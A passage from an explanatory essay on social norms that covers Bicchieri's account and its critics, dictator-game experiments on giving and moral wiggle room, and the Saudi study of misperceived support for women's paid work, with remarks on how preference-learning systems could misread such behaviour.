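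The test also cannot distinguish a norm follower from someone who simply dislikes unequal outcomes. Lahno discusses a model of such people by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. A player in this model might lose three-quarters of a unit for every unit of difference between her payoff and the other player's. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to her and mutual defection is worth 1, since the payoffs are equal in both cases. Defecting alone is worth 4 − 3 = 1, and cooperating alone is worth 0 − 3 = −3. She will cooperate with a cooperator, defect against a defector, and cheat when she has to choose between cheating and being cheated. A norm follower would do the same in all three cases, but this player pays no attention to what others think she ought to do.

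Bicchieri and Sontuoso warn against confusing a dislike of inequality with a social norm. They argue that the dislike is a fairly stable trait, while a norm is a particular group's solution to a particular kind of problem. To find out which one is influencing behavior, researchers have to change what people believe others think is right, as some experiments on sharing money have done.

Even selfish people may cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *r* of another one, and that the other player cooperates until his partner defects, then defects in every later round. Cooperating throughout is worth 2/(1 − *r*) on average. Defecting straight away is worth 4 + *r*/(1 − *r*), because the player gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round. Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting if *r* is two-thirds or more.

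Two neighbours who have helped each other for years may therefore be altruistic, benevolent, following a norm, averse to inequality, or just looking after their own long-term interests. Their behaviour shows that each preferred to go on helping under the conditions they were in, but not what either would do if the other stopped, if they were about to move away, or if nobody thought that neighbours ought to help.

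### Why people comply

Even after we have ruled out the other explanations and know that someone is following a social norm, she may have any of three motives, according to *The Rules We Live By*. She may fear what others will do if she breaks the norm, want to please them, or accept that they are right to expect her to follow it.

Someone who complies out of fear may approve of the norm, dislike it or have no opinion. Bicchieri (2014) mentions foreign women who cover their heads in a Muslim country without caring much about what the rule stands for. Someone who complies to please others shows that she cares about them or their good opinion. If they came to want the opposite, she might do that just as willingly.

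The third motive does involve endorsement. Someone who accepts other people's expectations as legitimate also accepts that they may criticise her for disappointing them. If she breaks the norm, she will feel the need to justify herself, if only in her own mind. But her endorsement depends on others keeping the norm too. Unlike someone who follows a rule unconditionally, she can regard "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" as a good reason.

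Fear and the wish to please both depend on other people finding out what she did, or at least feeling its effects. If she cooperates when nobody could ever know and her action makes no noticeable difference, only the third motive can explain her choice. Bicchieri concludes that a norm can survive in such conditions only if enough people regard the expectations behind it as reasonable.

The philosopher Jon Elster has suggested that guilt could also make people follow norms when they are alone. Bicchieri replies that people feel guilty only about disappointing expectations they consider legitimate. A man whose neighbours constantly lie to him will probably feel no guilt about lying to them, even if he believes they expect him to tell the truth. She makes a similar point about resentment, which would be irrational towards a computer that breaks down but reasonable towards a seller who knew about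 the fault and said nothing. On this view, guilt is a sign that someone accepts the norm, not a separate reason for following it.

This is plausible for adults who have thought about a rule, but less so for rules that people learned as children. Someone who has left a strict religion may feel guilty about working on the day of rest long after she stops thinking anyone has a right to object. If so, her guilt is poor evidence of what she now endorses.

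The utility function does not represent any of these differences. Lahno objects that a player who fears punishment and one who feels a real obligation undergo the same change in preferences, so the theory represents them in the same way. Two such players with a *k* of 2 would make identical choices as long as other people could see them. An observer could learn more by comparing their choices in public and in private. If a player's *k* dropped to 0 in private, fear or the wish to please had produced it.

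Lahno also argues that Bicchieri's normative expectations are not themselves normative. If I believe that my neighbours think I ought to share, my belief is about what they think. I could be certain of it and still think I have no duty to share. Lahno concludes that a theory built only on beliefs and preferences cannot explain what it is to be motivated by an obligation. That seems right, but it matters more to a philosopher of obligation than to someone who wants to predict behaviour. Because these expectations are beliefs about facts, researchers can measure them and check whether they are true. But holding them is not evidence that a person agrees with her neighbours.

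### Norms as shared attitudes

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood defend a different view in their 2013 book *Explaining Norms*, in which norms are made up of people's actual attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their definition. A principle is a norm in a group if two things are true:

1. A significant proportion of the members have attitudes that support the principle. They may judge that people should follow it, for instance, or feel indignant when someone does not.
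2. A significant proportion of the members know that a significant proportion have such attitudes.

Brennan and colleagues think that norms function to let people hold one another to account. In a group with a norm of cooperation, members are in a position to praise those who cooperate and blame those who don't. The norm doesn't guarantee that people will cooperate. This account also explains how a practice can acquire a social meaning. If everyone knows that the group cares about a practice, following it can show that a person shares the group's values and belongs to it.

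The two accounts disagree about cases in which people misjudge one another. Bicchieri describes a community where most women dislike wearing the veil, but each believes that the others wear it out of religious conviction and think that she should too. For Bicchieri this is a social norm, because the women would stop if their expectations changed. Under the rival definition it may not be a norm, because if few people really think that women ought to wear the veil, the first condition fails and the women are wrong to believe that their community has such a norm.

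The opposite disagreement can arise over bribery. Suppose most people in a country condemn it and know that most others do too, but would go on paying bribes even if they expected others to stop. Brennan and colleagues would say the country has a norm against bribery, which people break. Bicchieri would say it has no such social norm, because too few people have the conditional preference. She would count their condemnation of bribery as only a personal view.

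So what an observer learns from hearing that a group has a norm depends on the definition being used. Under Brennan and colleagues' definition, she learns that many members support the rule, but not that they would ever follow it. Under Bicchieri's, she can conclude that many would follow it if they had certain beliefs, even though none of them may support it. Bicchieri's definition is more useful for predicting what will happen if people's beliefs about one another change, while Brennan and colleagues' is more useful for working out what people would want if they could speak freely.

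Functional explanations of norms often face the objection that many norms are harmful or wasteful. The account of Brennan and colleagues is less open to this objection than most, since people can hold one another accountable under a bad rule as easily as under a good one. Bicchieri's definition has more difficulty here because it applies only to mixed-motive games, in which people could gain together. But as she says in the 2014 chapter, norms of honour killing do not seem to provide any collective good. Another of her examples is a group of motorcyclists who would take offence if a member turned up without his red bandanna, and it isn't obvious what temptation he resists by wearing it. The two kinds of expectation may well sustain both practices, so the restriction to mixed-motive games seems to exclude some of the norms that Bicchieri wants to explain.

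### The 2010 replies

Other critics accept that norms are equilibria but disagree about the game. The economist Herbert Gintis compares a norm to a choreographer who observes something about the world and then tells each player what to do. This is a correlated equilibrium, like the coin toss that earlier helped two friends choose a restaurant. It works well when the players have several equilibria to choose from. But in a single prisoner's dilemma between players who care only about money, each would do better to ignore an instruction to cooperate. A choreographer can get them to cooperate only if they already have some reason to obey, such as a dislike of breaking the norm. As Lahno explains, a norm in Bicchieri's model therefore both changes what the players want and helps them settle on one of the two equilibria that result.

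Bicchieri (2010), in *Norms, preferences, and conditional behavior*, replied to comments on her book by Gintis, by the philosopher Shaun Nichols, and by Brian Skyrms and Kevin Zollman. She took up three issues: how social norms relate to personal ones, how game theory should represent norms, and what a model of how norms emerge should show about the origin of normative expectations.

The last of these is a problem for any purely evolutionary explanation. A computer model can show cooperation spreading through a population because cooperators tend to meet one another and do well, even if the simulated players have no beliefs about duty. Such a model might explain why people in a village came to help each other with the harvest, but not why they think their neighbours would blame them for staying at home.

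## Sharing money with a stranger: experiments that change expectations

Someone who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma may be counting on the other player to do the same. The dictator game removes that reason for being generous. An experimenter gives one participant, the "dictator", a sum such as $10, and the dictator decides how much of it, if any, to give to an anonymous stranger. The stranger has to accept whatever he gets, and they play only once.

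A dictator who cared only about her own money would keep all of it. But List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, notes that usually more than 60 per cent of dictators give something, and that the average gift is roughly 20 per cent of the money. People who give may have a taste for fairness.

Economists have built models on this idea, including the Fehr–Schmidt model of people who dislike unequal outcomes. Suppose a dictator has $10 and loses *b* for every dollar by which she ends up ahead of the stranger. If she keeps *x* dollars, where *x* is at least 5, she is ahead by 2*x* − 10, so her payoff is

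*x* − *b*(2*x* − 10) = 10*b* + (1 − 2*b*)*x*.

If *b* is greater than one half, this falls as *x* rises, so she gives away half. If *b* is less than one half, she keeps everything. Nobody in this simple version would give $2, though real dictators often do. A model in which large gaps hurt more than small ones can allow for that.

In all these models, a dictator cares only about how much money each person ends up with, so her choice should not depend on what other dictators do, what the stranger will find out, or options she would never take. Researchers have varied each of these in experiments.

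### What other dictators did and thought

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, told some dictators that most earlier participants had been generous, and others that most had been selfish. They told further groups that most earlier participants thought dictators should be generous, or that most thought dictators should be selfish. The remaining groups learned both what most earlier participants had done and what most thought dictators should do, which sometimes conflicted.

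When the two kinds of information did not conflict, both affected what dictators expected and how much they gave. When they did conflict, only the information about what others had done affected dictators' choices. The dictators faced the same decision throughout, so a fixed taste for certain ways of dividing money cannot explain these differences.

The result partly supports Bicchieri's account of social norms. Someone who follows a norm only if others do has no reason to give once she learns that most people keep the money, no matter how many of them think giving is right. But her account also requires a normative expectation. If dictators follow a generous example even after hearing that most people think they should be selfish, their giving looks more like following a descriptive norm.

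Bicchieri and Dimant suggest that information about behaviour may be so powerful because people who hear that a practice is common often conclude that others approve of it. People do not always make the reverse inference. A sign that forbids littering, for example, has little effect in a place full of rubbish. Gächter and colleagues found something similar among 490 people who judged the traffic-light task. Those who saw others go through on red thought it less inappropriate to do so, although they approved of waiting as much as before. A message about what others did may therefore change both empirical and normative expectations. If so, Bicchieri and Xiao may have underestimated the importance of normative expectations by holding empirical expectations constant in their analysis.

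Other experiments suggest that opinions can matter by themselves. Bicchieri and Sontuoso report that Arthur Schram and Gary Charness told dictators what a group of uninvolved people thought they ought to do, and that this affected the dictators' choices. In *Dictator Game Giving*, Raihani and McAuliffe (2014) presented the two kinds of information separately in an online game, and the information about what dictators ought to do made the difference. So the order of strength that Bicchieri and Xiao found may not hold in every set-up.

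### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, gave dictators two options, A and B. The game had two versions, which differed only in what the stranger would get.

| | Dictator gets | Stranger gets in version 1 | Stranger gets in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| **B** | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When dictators knew that they were playing version 1, 74 per cent chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more. Other dictators knew only that the two versions were equally likely, but could click a button, at no charge, to find out which one they were playing. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 44 per cent did not click, and that 86 per cent of those chose A. Of all the dictators in this group who were playing version 1, only 37 per cent chose B.

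A dictator who cares only about the final amounts, and who would choose B in version 1, should click. She can then choose B if she is playing version 1, or A if she is playing version 2, where A is better for both people. Since 74 per cent chose B when they knew the facts, we would expect at least that many to click, but only 56 per cent did.

Having to click may put some dictators off, however, because it takes a moment and people tend to do nothing when they can. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed this difference in effort by asking each dictator to open one of two folders, only one of which showed the stranger's payoffs. They also prevented the experimenters from knowing who had chosen what. The share of dictators who chose B in version 1 still fell, from 78 per cent when they knew the stranger's payoffs to 22 per cent when they could avoid knowing them.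 Only 54 students took part, half of them as dictators, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann suggests that some people may instead think fairness demands less of them when they are unsure of the consequences. A dictator who doesn't know which version of the game she is playing gives the stranger $3 on average whether she chooses A or B, so she may see nothing wrong with taking the extra dollar. But she could easily have found out, and Spiekermann argues that people ought to find out when it is easy and would help them act better.

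*What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) separates three explanations that earlier work had conflated. People who stay ignorant may expect others to think less badly of them, may believe that a less demanding norm applies, or may expect to feel less guilty. Any of these could lead a dictator to choose A without pressing the button, so researchers need to measure each one directly.

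People can also adjust their ideas of fairness to suit themselves. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which each participant stuffed ten envelopes. Pay rates were arbitrary, but dictators always earned more than the people they were paired with. Each dictator then divided the pair's combined earnings, keeping 59 per cent on average. Next, the dictators divided the earnings of two other people in the same positions. They had nothing to gain this time, but they still gave more to the person with the higher rate. People who had not first divided money for themselves split the other two people's earnings equally.

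The dictators may have sympathised with someone in their own position. But they may also have persuaded themselves that a higher rate justified a larger share. Anyone who wants to know what people think is fair should therefore ask them before they have a stake in the answer.

### Paying to leave

Around 1970, the psychologist Samuel Gaertner had a Black caller phone white Americans, pretend he had dialled a wrong number with his last coin, and ask them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if he got as far as asking, but also more likely to hang up before he could. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) looked for the same kind of avoidance in the dictator game.

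Forty dictators decided how to divide $10 with someone who did not yet know about the game, and gave $2.40 on average. The researchers then offered each of them $9 to leave, in which case the other person would get nothing and never hear about the game. Anyone who cares only about the final amounts should refuse, because a selfish dictator could keep $10 and a generous one could keep $9 and give away $1. Yet 11 of the 40 accepted, including two who had planned to keep everything.

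Dana and colleagues suggest that these dictators cared about what the other person expected of them. We can express this as

*u* = *m* − *g*(*e* − *y*),

where *m* is the dictator's own money, *e* is what she thinks the other person expects, *y* is a gift no larger than *e*, and *g* measures how much she minds disappointing him. Suppose he would expect $5 if he knew about the game.

- If *g* is 2, giving $5 is worth 5 to her and keeping everything is worth 10 − 2 × 5 = 0, so she plans to give $5.
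- If *g* is 0.5, giving $5 is still worth 5, but keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so she plans to keep it all.

Leaving is worth 9 to both selfish and generous dictators, because a recipient who doesn't know about the game expects nothing from it. This explains why either type might pay to leave.

It also predicts that such dictators will have no reason to leave if the receiver cannot find out about the game. In a second study, the researchers tested this by adding any gift to the receiver's payment for a separate task, without saying where the money came from. Only one dictator left this private game. If people had just wanted to escape a difficult decision, more should have left.

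But the formula cannot explain everyone's behaviour. Anyone who gave more than $1 only to meet expectations would have been better off leaving with $9. About 27 of the 40 dictators had planned to give something, and only nine of them left. Some of the others may have cared about the stranger's welfare, thought that leaving was wrong, or wanted to stick to their decision.

Spiekermann reports a related experiment by Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner, in which 701 members of the public decided how to share either €1,000 or €3,000. When the receiver would not learn which sum it was, 7.6 per cent of those with €3,000 gave exactly €500, which would look like half of the smaller sum. When the receiver would learn, 2.6 per cent gave €500. Some people clearly wanted to look fairer than they were, but most did not try to do so in this way.

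### An option to take

List changed the dictator's options. In his basic game, both people had $5 and the dictator had another $5 to divide. He then let some dictators also take money from the other person. In a final version, everyone first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

| Dictator's options | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
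| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The option to take $1 halved the share of dictators who gave. A fixed taste for fair outcomes doesn't easily explain this. Someone who would rather give $1 than give nothing (and keep the whole $5) because the outcome is fairer should like taking $1 even less than giving nothing, so the option to take gives her no obvious reason to stop giving.

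List suggests that the available options influence what people think others expect. Giving nothing is the meanest thing a dictator can do if she can only choose how much to give, but it shows some restraint if she can also take money.

The source of the money also affected how much dictators took. When they had windfall money and could take up to $5, the median dictator took $4.50. When both people had worked for their money, only 13 of 47 dictators took anything, and about two-thirds left the amounts as they were. The possible outcomes were the same in both versions, so a model based only on outcomes should predict the same choices.

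### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen used the example of a dinner guest to explain how a sensible person's choice between two things can depend on what else is available. One apple is left in the fruit bowl. The guest would like it, but thinks it rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

If *x* is taking nothing, *y* is taking the first apple and *z* is taking the second, the guest chooses *x* from {*x*, *y*} but *y* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}. Under the usual revealed-preference approach, she has shown that she prefers *x* to *y* and also *y* to *x*. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as her aims, values or norms. The guest's choices make sense once we know about her manners.

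Her choices leave a trace that a preference learner could detect. Using β and *R* as in the earlier model of human error, we can write the ratio between the probabilities of *y* and *x* as

exp(β(*R*(*y*) − *R*(*x*))),

which does not depend on what else is in the bowl. Suppose that over many dinners the guest takes a lone apple 10 per cent of the time. When there are two, she takes nothing 10 per cent of the time and each apple 45 per cent of the time. The ratio is 1/9 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so no fixed values of *R*(*x*) and *R*(*y*) can fit both.

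Adding a second apple has made the guest more likely to choose the first. This could not happen if her tastes did not depend on the menu, even if they changed from day to day. On any day when she prefers the first apple to both the second apple and nothing, she would also choose it over nothing if it were the only apple.

List's results may show the same pattern. In the basic game, seven of 24 dictators, or 29 per cent, gave nothing. His averages imply that when dictators could also take $1, about ten of 46 did so and about 20, or 43 per cent, neither gave nor took anything. Doing nothing thus seems to have become more common when taking was allowed. The samples are too small for this comparison to be convincing by itself, although the fall in giving was too large to attribute to chance.

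A preference can depend on the menu for reasons other than a norm. Shoppers sometimes switch between two products when a third appears, and a guest might infer from the presence of a second apple that her host has plenty of fruit. This dependence shows only that the learner has left something out.

One remedy is to describe the options more fully. If "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when another remains" are different actions, the guest's choices fit a single reward function. But a learner needs to know which details matter. If every apple at every dinner counts as a different option, no two choices can be inconsistent, and the learner can't predict what the guest will do at the next dinner.

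### Measuring norms by matching answers

To predict behaviour from norms, researchers need to measure the norms separately from the behaviour. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber do this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). They describe a dictator's options to people who are not playing and ask them to rate how socially appropriate each one is. Raters earn money if their answer matches the most common answer in their group.

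The raters are therefore playing a coordination game, like people trying to give the same name to a face. They cannot talk to each other, but a shared idea of what is appropriate gives them a salient answer. Someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money will still rate it "very inappropriate" if she expects most others to. Her rating is evidence of what she thinks others think, not of her own view. The method works less well if something else is more salient than the norm, because raters would then earn more by coordinating on that.

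In one comparison, the dictator either started with all $10 or started with $5 and could take the stranger's $5. The possible outcomes were the same in both games, but raters thought it worse to end up with $10 by taking than by failing to give. Dictators were also more generous in the game where being selfish meant taking.

Ratings like these can also explain why an option to take reduces giving. Suppose a dictator with $5 to divide values each action at

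money + 2 × rating,

where ratings run from −1 to 1. The ratings below are invented.

| | Take $1 | Do nothing | Give $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rating if she cannot take** | – | −1 | −0.4 |
| **Value to her** | – | 5 − 2 = 3 | 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| **Rating if she can take** | −1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Value to her** | 6 − 2 = 4 | 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 | 4 + 0.2 = 4.2 |

She gives $1 if she cannot take anything, and neither gives nor takes if she can. She cares equally about money and about acting appropriately in both cases, but giving nothing seems less bad when she could have taken money. With real ratings, a learner could predict this change without assuming that her tastes had changed.

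### A rule with no purpose

People also differ in how much they care about doing what is appropriate. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov measure this in *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016) with a rule that serves no purpose. They use the original version of the traffic-light task, which has a stick figure and five lights instead of a circle and one light. The longer a person waits at the lights, the more she is willing to pay to follow a rule.

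Nobody else gains or loses, so a taste for fair outcomes cannot explain why people wait. Yet those who waited longer also tended to give more in a dictator game. This suggests that some dictators give because they see sharing as a rule that applies to them. A wish to please the experimenter could also lead the same people to both wait and give.

In Gächter and colleagues' single-light version, people who followed the rule gave up about 48 per cent of what they could have earned, compared with an average of 28 per cent for dictators in earlier experiments. When the researchers first asked questions that drew attention to the money, 58 per cent of participants waited, compared with 70 per cent when they did not ask. Many people may therefore follow a rule by default and reconsider when they notice what it costs them.

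Gächter and colleagues then added the usual reasons to obey a rule, one at a time.

| Consequence of going through on red | Share who waited |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| A charity loses a $1 donation | 61% |
| The charity loses $1, and there is a 10% chance of losing all one's money | 62% |
| The charity loses $1, and there is a 90% chance of losing all one's money | 78% |

Most of the rule-following occurred even when breaking the rule harmed no one and carried no punishment. But expectations remained even when participants were alone and anonymous. Among people who had not done the task, nearly 80 per cent thought others would find waiting very appropriate, and the median guess was that 60 per cent of participants would wait. Across two experiments, 22 or 23 per cent of people would wait whatever others did or thought, and Gächter and colleagues treat this share as a lower bound on respect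 for the rule itself.

In another experiment, participants did the task while watching the recorded moves of up to six others. Among those who saw no one else's moves, 77 per cent waited. Seeing everyone else obey made no clear difference, but when there were at least two others, a single rule-breaker reduced the share who waited by about eight percentage points. With six rule-breakers, the share fell to 55 per cent. In *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) again found that examples of rule-breaking led to more rule-breaking in a new task.

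An experimenter who states a rule has some authority, so people might care less about a rule that nobody had announced. Some people may also wait only because they are patient, although people followed rules at similar rates in a task without waiting, where the rule was to put balls in the bucket that paid less.

### What remains of a taste for fairness

Economists who explain giving by stable social preferences can point out that many people give even when nobody will judge them. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, compared an ordinary anonymous game with one in which the recipients did not know they were part of an experiment or where the money came from. They concluded that the people who still gave were acting on internal motives rather than responding to pressure from others. These people may care about the stranger or be following a moral norm, but in either case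 their preference does not depend on what the stranger thinks of them.

James Andreoni and John Miller gave people a series of dictator games and found that their choices obeyed the standard axioms of rational choice, as if other people's income were something they could buy. But a person who follows the same norm in a series of similar games will also make consistent choices.

A defender of stable preferences can also accept that expectations matter, and add to the list of things people want. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, for example, model people who care about their reputation for generosity as well as about money and the pleasure of giving. Such a person may give when others can see her choice and avoid the game when she can do so unnoticed, without any change in her preferences. In *Do the right thing*, Valerio Capraro and David Rand suggest that people differ in how much they care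 about doing what is right in general, rather than about equality or the total amount of money.

These wider accounts are much closer to Bicchieri's. Her norm-based utility function also allows a person's sensitivity to a norm to stay the same while their expectations change. Gächter and colleagues mention some evidence for this stability, from an experiment in which the same people did the bucket task twice, a month apart. 60.8 per cent followed the rule the first time and 62.2 per cent the second, and individuals behaved consistently.

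The experiments show that a fixed taste for particular outcomes cannot fully explain giving. They do not show that everyone who gives does so to meet other people's expectations, because two-thirds of the dictators who had planned to give something turned down the chance to leave with $9. An observer could find out which dictators want the stranger to have the money by watching what they give when the stranger will never know they had a choice.

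## Women's paid work in Saudi Arabia: a norm most men privately rejected

In the sharing experiments, researchers told the dictators what others thought. In ordinary life people have to guess, and everyone in a neighbourhood can guess wrong.

In 2017, fewer than 15 per cent of Saudi women aged 15 and over had a job. Husbands commonly had the final say on whether their wives worked, and in a national survey of young married men in early 2018, only 4 per cent said their wives were working outside the home. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested whether Saudi men opposed women working outside the home, as these figures might suggest.

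### The experiment in Riyadh

The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 and brought them to a hotel in groups of about 30. The men in each group came from the same part of the city, and on average each knew about half of the others. They answered questions anonymously on their phones, seated so that nobody could see anyone else's screen.

Each man said whether he agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside of the home", a statement included with others about the minimum wage and unemployment insurance. He then guessed how many of the other 29 men agreed. The man with the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

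In all, 87 per cent of the men agreed, but on average they guessed that only 63 per cent of the others in the room did. Nearly three-quarters guessed too low.

A random half of the men then saw a chart showing how many people in their session had agreed. Finally, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would email her each week about jobs outside the home. Of the men who had seen the chart, 32.0 per cent chose the service, compared with 23.5 per cent of those who had not.

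If the chart worked by correcting beliefs, it should have made no difference to men who already thought support was high. It had no clear effect on the 126 men who had guessed too high (30.9 per cent signed up without it and 28.2 per cent with it). Among the rest, 21.4 per cent signed up without the chart and 33.5 per cent with it. The contrast fits the explanation, but it could be due to chance because the first group was so small.

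### Three to five months later

The researchers later phoned the men and matched 381 of them to their earlier answers.

| What the husband reported | Had seen no chart | Had seen the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had been to an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| He would sign her up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
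| His average guess of support among neighbours | 43.9% | 56.6% |

The difference in employment is too small to distinguish from chance. The interview figures represent only 11 wives in one group and two in the other, and all the answers are husbands' reports about their wives.

It is also unclear why the wives of men who had seen the chart applied for more jobs. More of these men had signed up for the service, so its emails may have prompted some of the applications. The answers about driving lessons suggest a wider change, but the question was hypothetical. The men still put support at 57 per cent, so either the correction had only partly lasted or they had not fully applied it to their neighbours.

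In 2020 the researchers tried giving the information to women. A survey company offered 291 women a day's work, either phoning people from home for 200 riyals or interviewing them in shopping malls for 240 riyals plus travel costs. Half of the women first heard that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18 to 33 per cent, and the share who turned up there from 15 to 27 per cent.

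### How everyone can be wrong at once

Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a state in which people who privately hold the same view each believe that others hold a different one. It can sustain itself as follows:

1. A man has no objection to his wife taking a job, but he thinks that most of his neighbours would disapprove.
2. He discourages her, and she stays at home.
3. The neighbours can see that she has no outside job, but not why. He doesn't tell them, because admitting his view seems as risky as acting on it.
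4. Each neighbour takes the household as further evidence that people support the rule, and becomes more reluctant to break it himself.

Unlike the diners in the earlier example, who crowded into the wrong restaurant without knowing which one was better, these men know what they themselves think. It is odd that they don't suspect others of thinking the same, though this mistake is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a group of landlords who all said they would rent to an unmarried couple, yet estimated that only half of other landlords would. In the best-known studies, summarised in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students felt less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed the average student did.

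Saudi men seem to underestimate support for allowing women to work outside the home more when the men around them rarely discuss it. In another national survey, Bursztyn and colleagues asked 703 married Saudi men how often their male friends and relatives discussed the subject, and 59 per cent answered rarely or very rarely. Actual support in this sample was 84 per cent. Men whose circle discussed the subject very often estimated support at 80 per cent on average, while men whose circle hardly ever did estimated it at 44 per cent. Talking may have corrected their beliefs, but men who expect disapproval may also avoid the subject.

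None of this explains how the mistake began. Most people may once have supported the rule and then privately changed their minds. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, notes that public behaviour and institutions can sustain a perceived norm after private attitudes have shifted.

### Why more observation makes it worse

A simple calculation shows why watching their neighbours for longer may make people more confident in their mistake instead of correcting it.

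Suppose an observer knows that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the men in a town support the rule that wives should stay at home, and thinks the two equally likely. She assumes that men act on their own views, so that a supporter's wife always stays at home and an opponent's wife does so half the time. The probability of finding a given wife at home is then

- 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if 80 per cent support the rule, and
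- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 if 20 per cent do.

Each wife she finds at home multiplies the odds of widespread support by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. After 10 such households the odds are about 58 to 1, and after 20 they are more than 3,000 to 1.

If the men in fact act on what they think their neighbours believe, and they all think their neighbours support the rule, then a wife is just as likely to be at home whether her husband opposes the rule or supports it. Each household should therefore multiply the observer's odds by 1, and even ten thousand households would not change them. Her mistake is her assumption about why the men act as they do, and more data of the same kind cannot correct it.

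The neighbours are in her position, except that each also knows his own opinion. If he opposes the rule, that is evidence that others do too. On these numbers, his own opposition divides the odds of widespread support by 0.8/0.2 = 4. But seeing four neighbours' wives at home multiplies those odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5, which outweighs the evidence from his own opinion.

A preference learner would make the same mistake if it assumed that each household's choices reflected the husband's own wishes. It would infer that husbands prefer their wives to stay at home, and its confidence would increase with each household it observed. If a job site then used it to choose which vacancies to show married women, it might leave out jobs outside the home, which would help keep more wives at home and reinforce the wrong inference.

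### Did the men mean what they said?

The evidence for pluralistic ignorance depends on the men's private answers being sincere. Perhaps some opposed women's paid work but said they supported it because they thought the researchers wanted to hear that.

Bursztyn and colleagues checked this in a national survey of about 1,500 married men aged 18 to 35. Half of the men saw a list of three statements about the labour market and reported only how many they agreed with. They then answered a direct question about women working outside the home, and 82 per cent supported it. The other half saw the same list with a fourth statement, in support of women working outside the home, and also reported only how many they agreed with. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agreed with the fourth statement, without revealing any individual man's view. That share was 80 per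 cent, so few men seem to have been pretending to support women working.

The men in the hotel may have been unusual, since they were young, lived in the capital, owned smartphones and had at least some college education. The national survey also helps address part of this concern. Older men may think differently, but in a separate survey from 2010–11, 74 per cent of Saudi men over 35 said a married woman could work outside the home if she wished.

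A more serious limit is that a man may think women should be allowed to work and still want his own wife at home. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that students at King Saud University in Riyadh, when asked the same questions, also underestimated support. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family. In the Riyadh experiment, the wives were also not asked whether they wanted jobs.

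The researchers also did not ask the men for their own opinions again after showing them the chart. Some men may have changed their minds because they thought so many neighbours were probably right. This cannot be the main explanation for the chart's effect, because the effect was the same among men who had supported women's work from the start.

### Tests in other countries

For *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (2024), Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues surveyed 66,214 people in 60 countries. They asked some about women's freedom to work outside the home and others about giving women priority for leadership jobs. In every country, most men and most women supported the freedom to work, and respondents underestimated that support. On average, they underestimated men's support by 28.6 percentage points and women's by 13.1.

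This makes the Saudi finding look less peculiar to Saudi Arabia, but it also means we can infer less from a misperception alone. People underestimated support even in the United States, where 100 per cent of respondents were in favour and many women have jobs. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues find that people generally overestimate the share who hold a minority view. In Poland, for example, most people opposed giving women priority for leadership jobs, and respondents overestimated support for it by 20 points. So a gap between real and perceived opinion may have no effect on how people behave. To find out whether it does, researchers have to correct the belief and see what changes, as they did in Riyadh.

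In some places there is no hidden majority in favour of women working outside the home. Iversen, Barooah and colleagues (2026), in *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?*, questioned men and women from 903 households in north-western Bangladesh. More than 90 per cent approved of women earning money at home. But only 45 per cent of women and 41 per cent of men approved of the wife working outside the home in jobs such as fish processing or garment-making, and about one in five approved of her selling fish in the market.

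The villagers' guesses about one another were fairly accurate on average. People in the minority made the largest errors, because they overestimated how many of their neighbours agreed with them. Telling villagers the true figures for factory work would, if anything, have lowered their estimate of support. Iversen and colleagues conclude that correcting beliefs would help little there.

### How much corrections change, and for how long

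*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a study of pluralistic ignorance among language-model agents, cites earlier work on people as showing that revealing private beliefs rapidly changes behaviour. However, Bursztyn and Yang (2021), in *Misperceptions about Others*, combined the results of many field studies and found that corrections usually change what people believe about others but only sometimes change their behaviour, and often only straight afterwards.

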